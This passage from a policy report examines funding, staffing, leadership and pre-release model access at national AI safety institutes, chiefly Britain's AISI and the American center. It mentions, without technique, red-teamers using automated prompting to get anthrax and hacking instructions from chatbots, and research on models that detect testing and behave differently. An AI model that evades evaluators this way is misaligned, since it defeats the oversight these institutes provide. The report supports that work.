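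Even the full $20 million would average only about $1.2 million for each of the seventeen assignments. With $100 million, the average would be nearly $6 million.

### What testing costs

The cost of an evaluation depends heavily on its type. Trying to get round a model's refusals is one of the cheaper types. The New York Times watched four UK AISI specialists use an algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of prompts until it described how to make anthrax. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. Such attacks take little time once the team has the tools, but it has to repeat them whenever the developer changes the safeguards.

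Tests of AI agents use far more computing, because an agent may work for hours on one task. The 32-step attack that UK AISI uses in its cyber tests would take a skilled human about 20 hours. The total cost of model use is the number of models multiplied by the number of tasks, the attempts per task and the cost per attempt.

A modest cost per attempt adds up quickly when testers repeat each task enough times to trust the result. Suppose an attempt uses 50 million tokens, the word fragments by which developers measure and price model use, and the developer charges $5 per million. Each attempt then costs $250. Ten attempts at each of 100 tasks cost $250,000, and running the same set on four models costs $1 million, a tenth of the American center's annual appropriation. These prices and quantities are illustrative, and real ones vary widely.

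A developer can remove this cost by giving the testers free use of its models. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million in credits to Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from UK AISI and will use AI to detect biological threats. The government is contributing £100 million. The companies may value the credits at their normal prices, in which case the gift costs them less than £200 million. Even so, a public laboratory's use of AI models can be worth more than all the cash it receives. An institute that depends on free credits also has less money of its own to buy access if a developer withdraws them.

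Much of the remaining cost comes before the first run. Testers have to build practice networks, write biology questions with specialists, and find out how long skilled people take over the same tasks. Once the tests exist, running them on a second model is much cheaper. UK AISI has lowered this cost for others by publishing Inspect, free evaluation software that comes with more than 100 ready-made tests, according to hey.paris. But tests have to be replaced as models improve. When a model completes all 32 steps of an attack, the institute has to build a harder one to measure whether the next model is better.

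Institutes also pay outsiders to do research. The AI Security Institute says its research grants total more than £15 million. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* describes the first phase of one programme, in which £4 million was to fund around 20 projects, an average of about £200,000 ($270,000) each. If the American center divided its appropriation equally among its assignments, each share could fund two projects of this size, with almost nothing left for its own staff to work on that assignment.

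Secure facilities and large computers are harder to price because institutes can often borrow them. DSIT pays for the AI Research Resource, a set of public supercomputers, from a different part of its budget, so UK AISI's £66 million would not include any time it uses on them. Transformer reports that some members of Congress have considered moving the American center to another department. One candidate is the Department of Energy, which has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. Moving there could give the center expensive equipment without a larger appropriation, but it would have to share the equipment with the department's other programs.

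### What goes undone when money is short

An institute that is short of money can still test every model by running fewer attempts, but its results will be less certain. Claude Mythos succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, which left a range of about 7% to 65% for its true success rate. At the same observed rate, 40 attempts would have narrowed the range to roughly 17% to 47%. Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many runs.

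Outside research is also easy to cut, because grants expire and need not be renewed. When DSIT announced a fund for AI security research in 2025, it said that UK AISI would give priority to projects that would not happen without its support. If UK AISI does fund such projects, cutting their grants would end them.

System cards, in which developers report a model's tests and known risks at release, provide some evidence on the American side. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI discovered, but none from the American center. In 2024, the Schwartz Reisman Institute had already noted that a lack of resources cast doubt on whether the American institute could meet its goals.

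Money is probably part of the explanation, but the system cards cannot show how large a part, because the center may have found flaws that it reported privately or that the developers chose not to credit to it. A larger budget also would not have prevented the removal of the center's director or the halt to its published assessments.

Smaller institutes have to choose between subjects from the start. Australia's first job advertisements covered chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, cyberattacks, loss of control, influence operations and wider risks to society. hey.paris argues that this is too broad for A$29.9 million and that the institute should specialise, for example in how models perform in Australian public services. The argument is reasonable, because a small team can do little original work on each of five subjects. But a government may still want at least one adviser who understands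 each danger, even if all the testing happens abroad.

### Comparison with developers' spending

The New York Times report notes that worldwide investment in AI safety is tiny next to spending on building and selling AI. By its account, Anthropic's value may soon reach $900 billion, more than 200 times what it was in early 2023. A company's value is not its spending, but the biosecurity credits give an idea of the difference in scale. Through them, two developers promised one British laboratory model use worth more than three times UK AISI's planned annual budget.

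Such gaps between developers' spending and institutes' budgets do not show how much money a public institute needs, though people often cite them as proof that institutes need much more. Developers spend most of their money on things that an institute does not have to buy to test a finished model, such as data centres, training runs and service for millions of customers. The gaps do show that a developer could pay for thorough testing of its own models without much strain.

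An institute's costs depend on how many models it has to test, how many risks it has to cover and how long each test takes. If a developer spends twice as much on training but still releases one model a year, the institute can run the same tests for about the same money, unless the new model costs more to use or needs harder tests. If the developer releases two models a year without increasing its own budget, the institute's running costs for that company roughly double. Developers' spending affects an institute more directly through the job market, because they compete for the same specialists.

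A more useful estimate would start from an institute's duties. For each duty, it would set out how many models must be tested, how many attempts each test needs, and what the staff, computing and facilities cost. H.R. 9363 would order a study that could produce such an estimate for the American center, but the bill would also fix the authorization at $20 million before the study was finished.

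## Staff, pay and leadership

AI companies and public institutes compete for the same technical specialists, who make up only about half of the staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute's June 2026 job advertisement, *Director AISI*, gives a total of approximately 200 staff, of whom "over 100" are technical. The others work in policy, operations and national security. A month earlier, The Indian Express reported roughly 100 employees, probably counting only technical staff, since the institute is unlikely to have doubled in size in a month.

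The size of the US center is less certain. Transformer wrote in July that UK AISI had more than three times as many staff. That would put the US center at 66 people at most if Transformer was using the British figure of 200, or 33 at most if it was using 100.

The total staff of the European Commission's AI Office is a poor measure of how many people there can test a model. In May 2024 the Commission planned for more than 140 staff, including lawyers, economists and assistants, and only one of the office's five original units dealt with AI safety. If the units were equal in size, the safety unit would have had about 28 people, though this is a rough estimate based on an old plan.

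Staff at the smaller institutes are harder to count because many of them work for another body. France's institute links existing public agencies and laboratories, which continue to employ their own experts. In Germany, two regulators currently supply the institute's core staff.

### How Britain hires around its own rules

British law normally requires the civil service to recruit on merit through fair and open competition, which takes time. In 2024 UK AISI raised this problem with the Civil Service Commission, which regulates these appointments. The specialists UK AISI wanted were used to companies where they could start work about a week after applying, according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026).

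The law that requires open competition also lets the commission make exceptions when the needs of the civil service justify them. DSIT, then the institute's parent department, had to make a business case first. It argued that the team had to start work quickly and that nobody elsewhere in government had the skills. The commission then tried a "class approval", which covers a type of role, so the institute did not need a separate exception for each person. It let the institute hire a small number of people without an open competition if the roles fitted the description and the candidates went through technical and behavioural interviews. The commission monitored how the institute used the approval and later allowed it more exceptions. Other organisations now have the same arrangement.

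The commission publishes the exceptions it approves at Pay Band 2 and above, roughly director level. Most researchers rank well below that, so the public has to rely on the commission to check that the institute chooses them fairly. The commission is also describing its own project, and it gives no figures for how many people the institute hired this way or how much time this saved.

The AI Security Institute also advertises jobs openly. Its advertisement *Misuse Red Team*, which closed on 30 September 2026, lists up to six hiring stages: an initial assessment, a screening call, a research interview, a technical assessment, a behavioural interview and a final interview with senior leaders. Few candidates are likely to complete all six within a week.

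According to the AI Security Institute's *Careers*, the institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas, while non-technical recruits must meet the usual civil service nationality requirements. Xander Davies, one of the leaders of the misuse red team, is a 25-year-old American.

Security vetting is harder to speed up because national security clearance usually requires recent residence in the UK (at least two years for the two lower levels and ten for the highest). Not every role needs clearance, so a researcher who has just arrived from abroad can start testing safeguards, but may have to wait years to work on the most sensitive intelligence.

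### What Britain pays

UK AISI pays its technical staff a civil service base salary plus a "technical allowance". The table combines the September 2026 advertisement with a copy of an earlier one that the job site Jobijoba carried in April 2025.

| Level | Total pay, both dates | Base, April 2025 | Base, September 2026 | Allowance, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £35,720 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 |
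| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £42,495 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £55,805 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £68,770 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £68,770 | £74,605 | £70,395 |

The allowance almost doubles the base salary at the top level. Staff can spend it as they like, but it does not count towards their pensions. The government's pension contribution is 28.97% of base salary, or about £21,600 a year at level 7. If the allowance counted, the contribution would be about £42,000.

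Base salaries rose by 8% to 12% between the two advertisements, but the institute cut the allowance by the same amount, so total pay did not change. Staff received a larger pension contribution but no increase in monthly pay, so inflation has reduced what that pay can buy.

Pay is capped at £145,000 (about $195,000) for everyone except senior leaders. The Indian Express reports that many of the staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Even a $2 million package would be about ten times the cap.

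The institute could afford a modest pay rise, but no likely increase would let it compete on pay alone. If 100 technical staff earned an average of £105,000, their pay and pensions would cost about £12 million a year, a fifth of the institute's planned £60 million budget. Paying each of them another £50,000 would add £5 million. Matching $2 million offers for all of them would cost about $200 million a year, two and a half times the planned budget.

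The institute pays lower salaries but offers access to several unreleased models, freedom to publish, research without pressure to build a product, and influence on government. This seems to attract at least some people. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with bringing top technical talent into government despite its lower salaries. However, the paper's evidence is the Civil Service Commission's account, so it is not independent confirmation. The number of people who declined the institute's offers because of the pay would be more informative.

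### Routes into the American and European bodies

The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress in July 2026 that testing experts could easily earn more in the private sector. According to FedScoop, he wanted the center to attract talented people for "tours of duty", limited periods in government before they return to their careers. The ordinary ceiling on federal salaries is just under $200,000, close to UK AISI's.

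People can join the center in several ways. NIST's December 2025 notice mentions federal hiring and guest researcher arrangements. Direct-hire authority lets an agency skip the usual rating and ranking of applicants where the government has declared a severe shortage of candidates or a critical need. This speeds up hiring but does not raise pay. If enacted, H.R. 9363 would also allow 15 specially appointed experts.

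Federal agencies can also borrow staff from universities and nonprofits under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, so academics can work in government without giving up their university posts. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that when Georgetown University researcher Benjamin Buchanan joined the Biden White House, the university kept paying his salary and benefits and the government reimbursed it every month. The act does not cover AI companies, so a developer cannot use it to lend engineers to the center.

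The European Commission can hire specialists as temporary or contract agents, who do not have to pass the general competition for permanent officials. Contract agents in the Commission's own departments can stay at most six years. Candidates normally need EU citizenship, which excludes most of the American researchers whom UK AISI can hire.

Institutes can also work around low public pay through secondments, in which another employer lends them staff for a fixed period. UK AISI accepts secondees and uses consulting contracts. Japan's institute draws on people from ministries and companies. Secondees usually return to their employer, so the institute needs a way to keep their knowledge.

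### The American directors

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, left in February 2025, soon after President Trump took office, and later joined Anthropic. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the center, but replaced him within days.

Accounts differ on whether Burns ever took up the post. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the department selected someone else while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. Transformer wrote that the White House removed him four days into his tenure, partly out of hostility to Anthropic. The company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the defense secretary had declared it a supply chain risk. Both accounts could be largely right, because White House pressure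 would explain why the department changed its mind so quickly.

The department then chose Chris Fall, a scientist with a long career in government. Fall had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science and served as acting chief scientist at the Office of Naval Research, according to Johnson's *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*. He resigned in July. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the appointment had always been temporary. That is hard to reconcile with the department's April statement, quoted by Mitchell, which introduced Fall as "the next Director" and praised the leadership he would bring, but did not indicate that he would soon leave.

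Arvind Raman, who had been head of NIST for only three weeks, then became acting director while keeping that job. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), a copy of the Associated Press story, reported that the center still had no permanent director, almost four months after Fall resigned.

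The center kept testing models through these changes. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, the same month the department replaced Burns with Fall. The turnover probably harms the center's other work more than its testing, because a director negotiates with companies, recruits staff and argues the center's case in Washington. An acting director who also runs NIST has less time for this. But even a full-time director may have little influence. Transformer reports that Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic about Mythos, but the center had little say in the export decision.

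The Burns case could also deter the people Kratsios wants to recruit. A researcher thinking of leaving a company for a tour of duty now knows that the administration may hold their work there against them.

### Changes at the top in Britain

UK AISI has also had gaps in its leadership. Adam Beaumont, a former chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, became interim director in September 2025 and was still interim in May 2026. In June the institute was advertising for both a director and a chief research officer (AI Security Institute, *Chief Research Officer*). The two are to run the institute as equals, with the chief research officer responsible for science and the director for policy, national security and operations.

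Several of the people who built up the AI Security Institute's research have left or stepped back. Its careers page lists Geoffrey Irving as a former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as a former research director, and in October the institute was still inviting expressions of interest in the post of research director. Jade Leung was its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI until the end of September 2026, when she gave up both full-time jobs for personal reasons. She became the institute's vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

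Britain handled Leung's departure better than the United States handled its changes of director, because the British government announced it in advance and kept her as an adviser. The institute could still lose some influence. Leung was the prime minister's main adviser on AI while also working at the institute, so she knew its work in detail, and her successor may not come from the institute.

### People who come from AI companies

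According to the misuse red team's job advertisement, new hires will work with former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety at the US center, once led OpenAI's work on aligning its models. Such people know from experience how developers build safeguards and where the weak points tend to be. The Indian Express reports that companies do not tell UK AISI how they train their best models. Former employees can fill part of that gap, though they may still owe their old employers confidentiality.

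Owning shares in AI companies is the most obvious conflict of interest. Ian Hogarth, who cofounded UK AISI and now chairs it, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. He called this an "expensive" choice because Anthropic's value has risen so much since.

British civil servants must declare shareholdings that their official position could affect and follow their department's instructions about keeping or selling them. US criminal law bars federal employees from taking part in official decisions that affect their financial interests, so a recruit with shares in an AI developer normally must sell them, get a waiver or stay out of work on that company. US ethics rules can also keep an employee out of matters involving a former employer for a year, unless the agency gives permission.

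Recusal works badly in a small team. If one of four testers comes from Anthropic and has to avoid its models, the team loses a quarter of its capacity to test models from one of the few companies that matter most, including the tester who knows those models best. Selling the shares solves more of the problem because it removes the financial interest and lets the person keep testing.

Even after a sale, a tester who hopes to work at a company later may hesitate to embarrass it, and people on a tour of duty are expected to go back. The red team may also work on research projects with Anthropic and OpenAI, whose safeguards it tries to break. So far there is little sign that this has made the team lenient, since UK AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. But the institute keeps much of its research private, so outsiders cannot tell whether it treats every company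 equally.

Britain's Business Appointment Rules can delay or restrict the jobs officials take after leaving government. On 17 November 2026 the Civil Service Commission published a review of how these rules apply to senior civil servants, diplomats and special advisers. Most of UK AISI's researchers are probably too junior to count as senior civil servants, and the rules are lighter for junior staff. The people who test a company's models every day may therefore find it easier to join that company than their director would. Stricter rules would reduce this conflict of interest but also make a temporary job at the institute less attractive, because a researcher who has to wait a year or two before returning to industry gives up far more than the difference in salary.

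Critics also object to indirect ties to AI companies. Buchanan's research centre at Georgetown received $97 million between 2019 and 2021 from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz argued that fellows such as Buchanan might be shaping policy for their organisations' funders. Buchanan replied that he had followed all the ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff, and that Trump had used the same hiring authority. The Washington Examiner notes that donors often support people who already agree with them, so a funding link does not prove that the donor influenced anyone. This case concerns the White House, not the US center, but the same question would arise if the center borrowed staff from organisations with such donors.

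### Talent and headcount

For some of the work, a few very good people matter more than a large staff. An algorithm like the one in the anthrax test takes unusual skill to develop, but a small team can then run it repeatedly. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation software, so the work of its developers saves time at those organisations too.

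Talent helps less when an institute has to cover many subjects. Even at the upper estimate of 66 staff, the US center has fewer than four people for each of its seventeen assignments, and at the lower estimate it has fewer than two. According to Transformer, many people think the center has some of the best technical talent in Washington, yet the system cards for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable credit it with no discoveries. This is weak evidence about the effect of staff numbers, but it counts against the idea that talent can make up for any shortage of staff.

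The non-technical half of UK AISI's staff also contributes to its technical work. The institute promises its researchers "extensive operational support" so that they can concentrate on research. Without that support, they would spend part of their time negotiating with companies, arranging secure computers and briefing ministers.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the technical staff the institute's "most critical asset" and warn against overstretching them, for example by making the institute a research funder. The advice is reasonable on staff time, but grants can also give the institute access to talent it could not hire. The institute's Alignment Project has awarded more than £27 million to over 60 teams worldwide. Their members can work on the institute's problems without moving to London, passing security vetting or accepting a civil service salary.

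## How institutes get access to unreleased models

In Britain and the United States, an institute can test a model before release only if the developer agrees. The developer also decides much about the test, including which version of the model the testers get and how long they have with it.

### One evaluation from start to finish

The institute and the developer first sign a general agreement, often before the model exists. According to NIST, the US center's agreements cover testing before and after release as well as other research, and are worded to allow for rapid changes in AI. NIST's announcement mentions no minimum testing time and no rule about who may publish the results, so the two sides might settle these points for each model. A developer can refuse to sign or withdraw later.

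The next step is to choose a model and a date. Only the developer knows its release plans, so it has to tell the institute that a model is coming. Institutes may not test every model. Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, wrote to a parliamentary committee in September 2026 that the institute could test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Concentrating on the largest advances makes sense for an institute with little more than 100 technical staff. But it makes it hard for outsiders to tell when a developer has refused access, because a model missing from the institute's reports may have seemed too minor to test.

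The developer then decides what form the access takes. The simplest is the ordinary interface, where testers send prompts and read answers as a customer would. This is enough to test how well the safeguards hold, but refusals can hide what the model can do. Developers can solve this by supplying a version with reduced safeguards or none, and NIST says they "frequently" do so for the US center. A thorough evaluation needs both versions. Testers use the one without safeguards to measure the model's dangerous capabilities, and the one meant for release to measure how much work an attacker would have to do to reach them.

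Deeper access covers a model's internals, which can mean its weights (the numbers it learned in training) or its activations (the values it computes while answering). The Indian Express describes research at UK AISI on whether models recognise that they are being tested and change their behaviour. Access to internals is useful here because such a model could mislead testers who see only its answers, but its activations might reveal this. Developers have a good reason to refuse, however, because anyone who steals the weights has the whole model. They can reduce the risk by letting testers examine the internals on the company's own computers.

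The developer also decides how long early access lasts. An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 asks developers to give the US government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive them. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that allowed three would still meet the order's terms.

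A short deadline harms some kinds of testing more than others. Testers can run ten attempts at a cyberattack at once if the developer allows enough use of the model, but it is harder to speed up tasks such as reading the records of long runs or building a harder test when the model completes the old one. Testers may also have to start again if the developer changes the model shortly before release. A rushed test will probably make the model look weaker than it is. MLex reports that a testing institute made a similar argument in August 2026 about cheap evaluations, which it said could distort decisions about whether to release a model.

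When the testers find a problem, they tell the developer. Xander Davies of UK AISI's red team told the New York Times that companies "try to fix it, report something back to us". If there is time, the institute can test the fix and look for a way around it. The developer can refuse to cooperate at this stage too, by releasing the model without a fix or by not explaining what it changed. An institute without binding power cannot delay the release, but it can warn other parts of its government, which can then prepare for the danger or pressure the company.

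Developers have the least direct control over the publication step, unless the agreement gives them a say. UK AISI released its findings on Claude Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, but it shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. Secrecy is often justified, because a detailed account of how to get past a safeguard would help attackers. It may also help the institute stay on good terms with developers, since a company that dislikes a report can withhold its next model. Governments can also block publication, and the Trump administration stopped the US center from releasing its assessments.

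### The American agreements

The US institute announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, on 29 August 2024. The agreements gave it access to each company's major new models before and after release. In late 2024 the institute and UK AISI jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the companies released them.

On 5 May 2026 the center added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as partners and said it had renegotiated its "previously announced partnerships", which it did not name. These were most likely the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* instead interprets the announcement to mean that the three new partners had renegotiated earlier deals of their own.

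By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. That is about two a month since the first agreements, which is a lot for a body with fewer than 70 staff. However, the figure may include models that were already public, since NIST gives it just after a sentence that mentions testing both before and after release. It also doesn't show how long the tests took, or whether each evaluation covered a different model or some models were tested several times.

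The 2026 agreements also allow testing in classified settings. This matters most for weapons, because a tester may need to compare a model's answer with secret information to judge whether it would help someone build a nuclear or biological weapon. Neither the question nor the answer can then go through an ordinary office computer. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, which the center convenes. NIST says only that the agreements support classified testing, though Nextgov/FCW's article can suggest that all of the companies' models will go through it. The center's published mission still describes its own evaluations as unclassified, so the classified work may fall mainly to its partner agencies.

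The June executive order created a second route for the US government to get early access to models. It required agencies including the National Security Agency to develop a classified test of cyber abilities and use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that officials had until 1 August to design a voluntary framework in which developers could ask whether a model qualifies, provide early access, and help choose the trusted partners that would receive it next. The government would have to protect the developer's confidential information and guard against leaks by its own staff. The order does not impose licensing or mandatory testing, or give the government a veto over launches, according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access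 to Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The new route does not necessarily replace the center's agreements. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that assessments under the order may build on the center's existing evaluations. A developer could still end up preparing the same model for two sets of American testers, and then for any foreign ones.

### The British agreements

UK AISI's agreements are also voluntary and cover models before deployment, but the public saw little of these tests at first. The first results it published, in May 2024, covered five models that were already publicly available, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. Outsiders therefore could not yet judge how effective the voluntary promises made at Bletchley Park were, though the results do not show that developers were refusing access.

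The institute's access was much better by 2026. In April it was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test Mythos. In June a minister told the House of Lords that it had been "one of only a handful of organisations" with access to both Mythos and Fable before their release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Britain is in a weaker position than the United States because almost all the models it wants to test belong to American companies. Even Google DeepMind, which is based in London, has an American parent company. British access therefore depends on both the developer and the US government, which may want to restrict where the models go.

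On 12 June 2026, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for foreign nationals. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, identifies the order as an export control directive. The order was temporary, and UK AISI had already done its pre-release tests, but the same order a few weeks earlier could have prevented them.

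### September 2026: the White House asks to go first

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving UK AISI access to it. This was the first time the company had excluded the institute from its pre-release tests, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which draws on a Financial Times report. British officials told the Financial Times they feared a wider protectionist trend among American companies. Publicly, the Cabinet Office said the institute was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release a week earlier.

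Anthropic said in its announcement that the model was available only to a set of American organisations, and that the company was coordinating with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad. The institute gave the same explanation in its letter to Parliament that month.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official told Politico that the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official said this was because the developers were American companies, and that it had been "our policy with every new frontier model".

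A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic would not discuss the request with Politico, OpenAI would not discuss it with Bloomberg, and the White House did not respond to either outlet. In its statement, the British government did not mention the request and said that the institute continued to work closely with the US government and both companies.

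The request concerned the order of testing and did not rule out British tests. It resembles the June executive order, which gives the US government access to a model before trusted partners. But testing second can be almost as bad for an institute as being refused access. If the American review lasts 30 days and the developer wants to launch on day 31, the British institute has no time to test the model before release. The request would do little harm only if developers finished their models earlier or waited longer to launch them.

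It is unclear whether Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the request. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says it did, while Stan relays Politico's more careful judgement that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to the request. The model came out more than three weeks before Politico's story, and neither side has published the date of the request. UK AISI also tested Astra, so if the policy covered every new frontier model, either the US had finished reviewing Astra before the British tests began, or OpenAI did not follow the policy for that model.

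Both companies could legally have refused, since this was a request and not an order like the one in June. Anthropic had received that order three months earlier, and the defense secretary had already declared the company a supply chain risk, so it had little reason to risk refusing a request from the same administration.

British ministers then spent several weeks trying to change the policy. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, later said they had raised it at King Charles's gathering of leading AI developers at Dumfries House in Scotland, and at the UN General Assembly in New York. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision after Narayan's lobbying. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), American developers could again give the institute early access without coming into conflict with the administration.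 Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions.

Narayan announced the result in a speech the next day. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, he said the government had been working to "retain" access to the most powerful models before release. Reuters noted that ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely, so the government could present what newspapers described as a reversal as continuity.

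Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, and the actual gap may have been longer or shorter. For Mythos 5.1, the gap lasted at least 40 days, from the launch on 1 September to the Telegraph report, and possibly longer, because Anthropic was permitted but not obliged to share the model. Narayan's speech named only one model that the institute was testing, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and the reported request had not mentioned Google.

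When Bloomberg asked Narayan how durable the arrangement was, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. But he was very confident that the institute would be able to test the latest generation of models.

Governments could make access more durable by negotiating guarantees with each other. Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey recommended such guarantees in 2026, along with listing the loss of access to frontier AI in national risk registers. They were mainly concerned with Britain's ability to use foreign models, but the same guarantees could cover testing. The US government was apparently the obstacle in September, so an agreement between governments would address that problem more directly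 than another agreement with a company. A later administration could still break the agreement, but it would have to do so openly.

### Why developers agree, and when they might stop

An evaluation gives a developer free work from specialists, some of whom know things its own staff do not. A former intelligence officer may know how states attack computer networks, and a weapons expert may know which missing detail would make a recipe work. Learning about a flaw from an institute before release also costs a company much less than learning about it from a criminal afterwards.

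Some executives may also have wanted outside scrutiny for its own sake. The Indian Express traces UK AISI to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of development was "surprising even to them". This is his account of a private conversation, but it fits with the companies' decision at Bletchley Park later that year to back joint testing.

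Companies also have a reputational reason to grant access. A company that says a government institute has tested its model looks more responsible than one that tested the model alone, even if the institute did not call it safe. Refusing access makes a company look less responsible, especially if all its competitors take part. According to a legal analysis of the June order, published on Mondaq, the voluntary American framework may be close to mandatory in practice, because companies that stay out risk reputational damage and national security scrutiny.

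Companies may also hope that voluntary testing will make binding rules seem unnecessary. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, welcomed the May 2026 agreements and praised the US center for bringing companies together "on a voluntary basis". It also wants the federal government to lead on evaluating frontier models, which would suit companies that want to avoid dealing with a different tester in each state. The Associated Press reports that OpenAI asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. Both organizations might take these positions to avoid regulation or simply because they want a competent tester, and their public statements are not enough to tell which.

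An institute's free expertise is worth less to a company that can get similar help elsewhere. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have been promoting independent firms that evaluate their safety practices. The companies can limit what these firms see or stop using them, so the firms are less demanding partners than a government. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, told the Associated Press that this leaves the mission of government evaluators unclear. Public institutes still have an advantage in their access to secret information, which private firms usually lack.

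Competition can also make companies less willing to cooperate. When two companies are about to release similar models, one that delays its release by two weeks for testing may lose customers to the other, and it could lose more if the tests find a serious problem. Concern for reputation is a weaker incentive to cooperate than one might expect, because outsiders often do not know that a test was due, and a company can always say that the institute will get the model later.

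The hope of avoiding regulation motivates companies only while regulation seems possible. Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for binding safety requirements, which gives American companies less reason to try to prevent such requirements. That may be changing, since his AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Some British politicians want stricter rules for American developers, but developers that can sell elsewhere have less to fear from a British law than from an American one.

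After Mythos, the *AI Next Steps Letter* (2026) asked which policies would be needed if a company withheld access from the US government "for financial or political reasons". Four months later, the British institute went without access, apparently because the company followed its own government's wishes. A developer can value an institute's findings and still decide that sharing a model with it has become too politically risky.

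### Whether voluntary access is faster and deeper

Supporters of voluntary access can argue that companies share more when they expect help than when they fear a fine. A law has to define in advance which models it covers and what a developer must provide, so a cautious company will provide exactly that and have its lawyers dispute any further requests. Under a voluntary agreement, the company can hand over an unfinished model without safeguards at short notice. Its engineers can also explain the model to the testers, and they can speak more freely if the institute is not looking for violations.

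The best evidence for this view comes from Anthropic's Claude Mythos. UK AISI tested the model and published its assessment within a week of the announcement. At about the same time, Politico contacted officials at eight European national cybersecurity agencies, and only Germany's confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic about the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The German agency had learned something about how Mythos worked but had not been able to test it. The EU AI Office was in contact with Anthropic under a voluntary code of practice but did not say whether it had access to the model.

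This evidence is weaker than it appears, because the European bodies were not using compulsion. The Commission could not enforce the EU AI Act against developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. In April the AI Office depended on developers' goodwill, as UK AISI did, but had less of it. The comparison suggests that a strong technical record and long relationships help an institute get better voluntary access. It does not show how either body would compare with a regulator that had used its powers.

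The evidence on depth of access is mixed too. The US center often receives models with reduced safeguards, and it is hard to write a law guaranteeing equally good cooperation. But after three years of goodwill, companies still do not tell UK AISI how they train their models. Companies would rather keep this information private, so a legal duty to disclose it may be the only way to get it.

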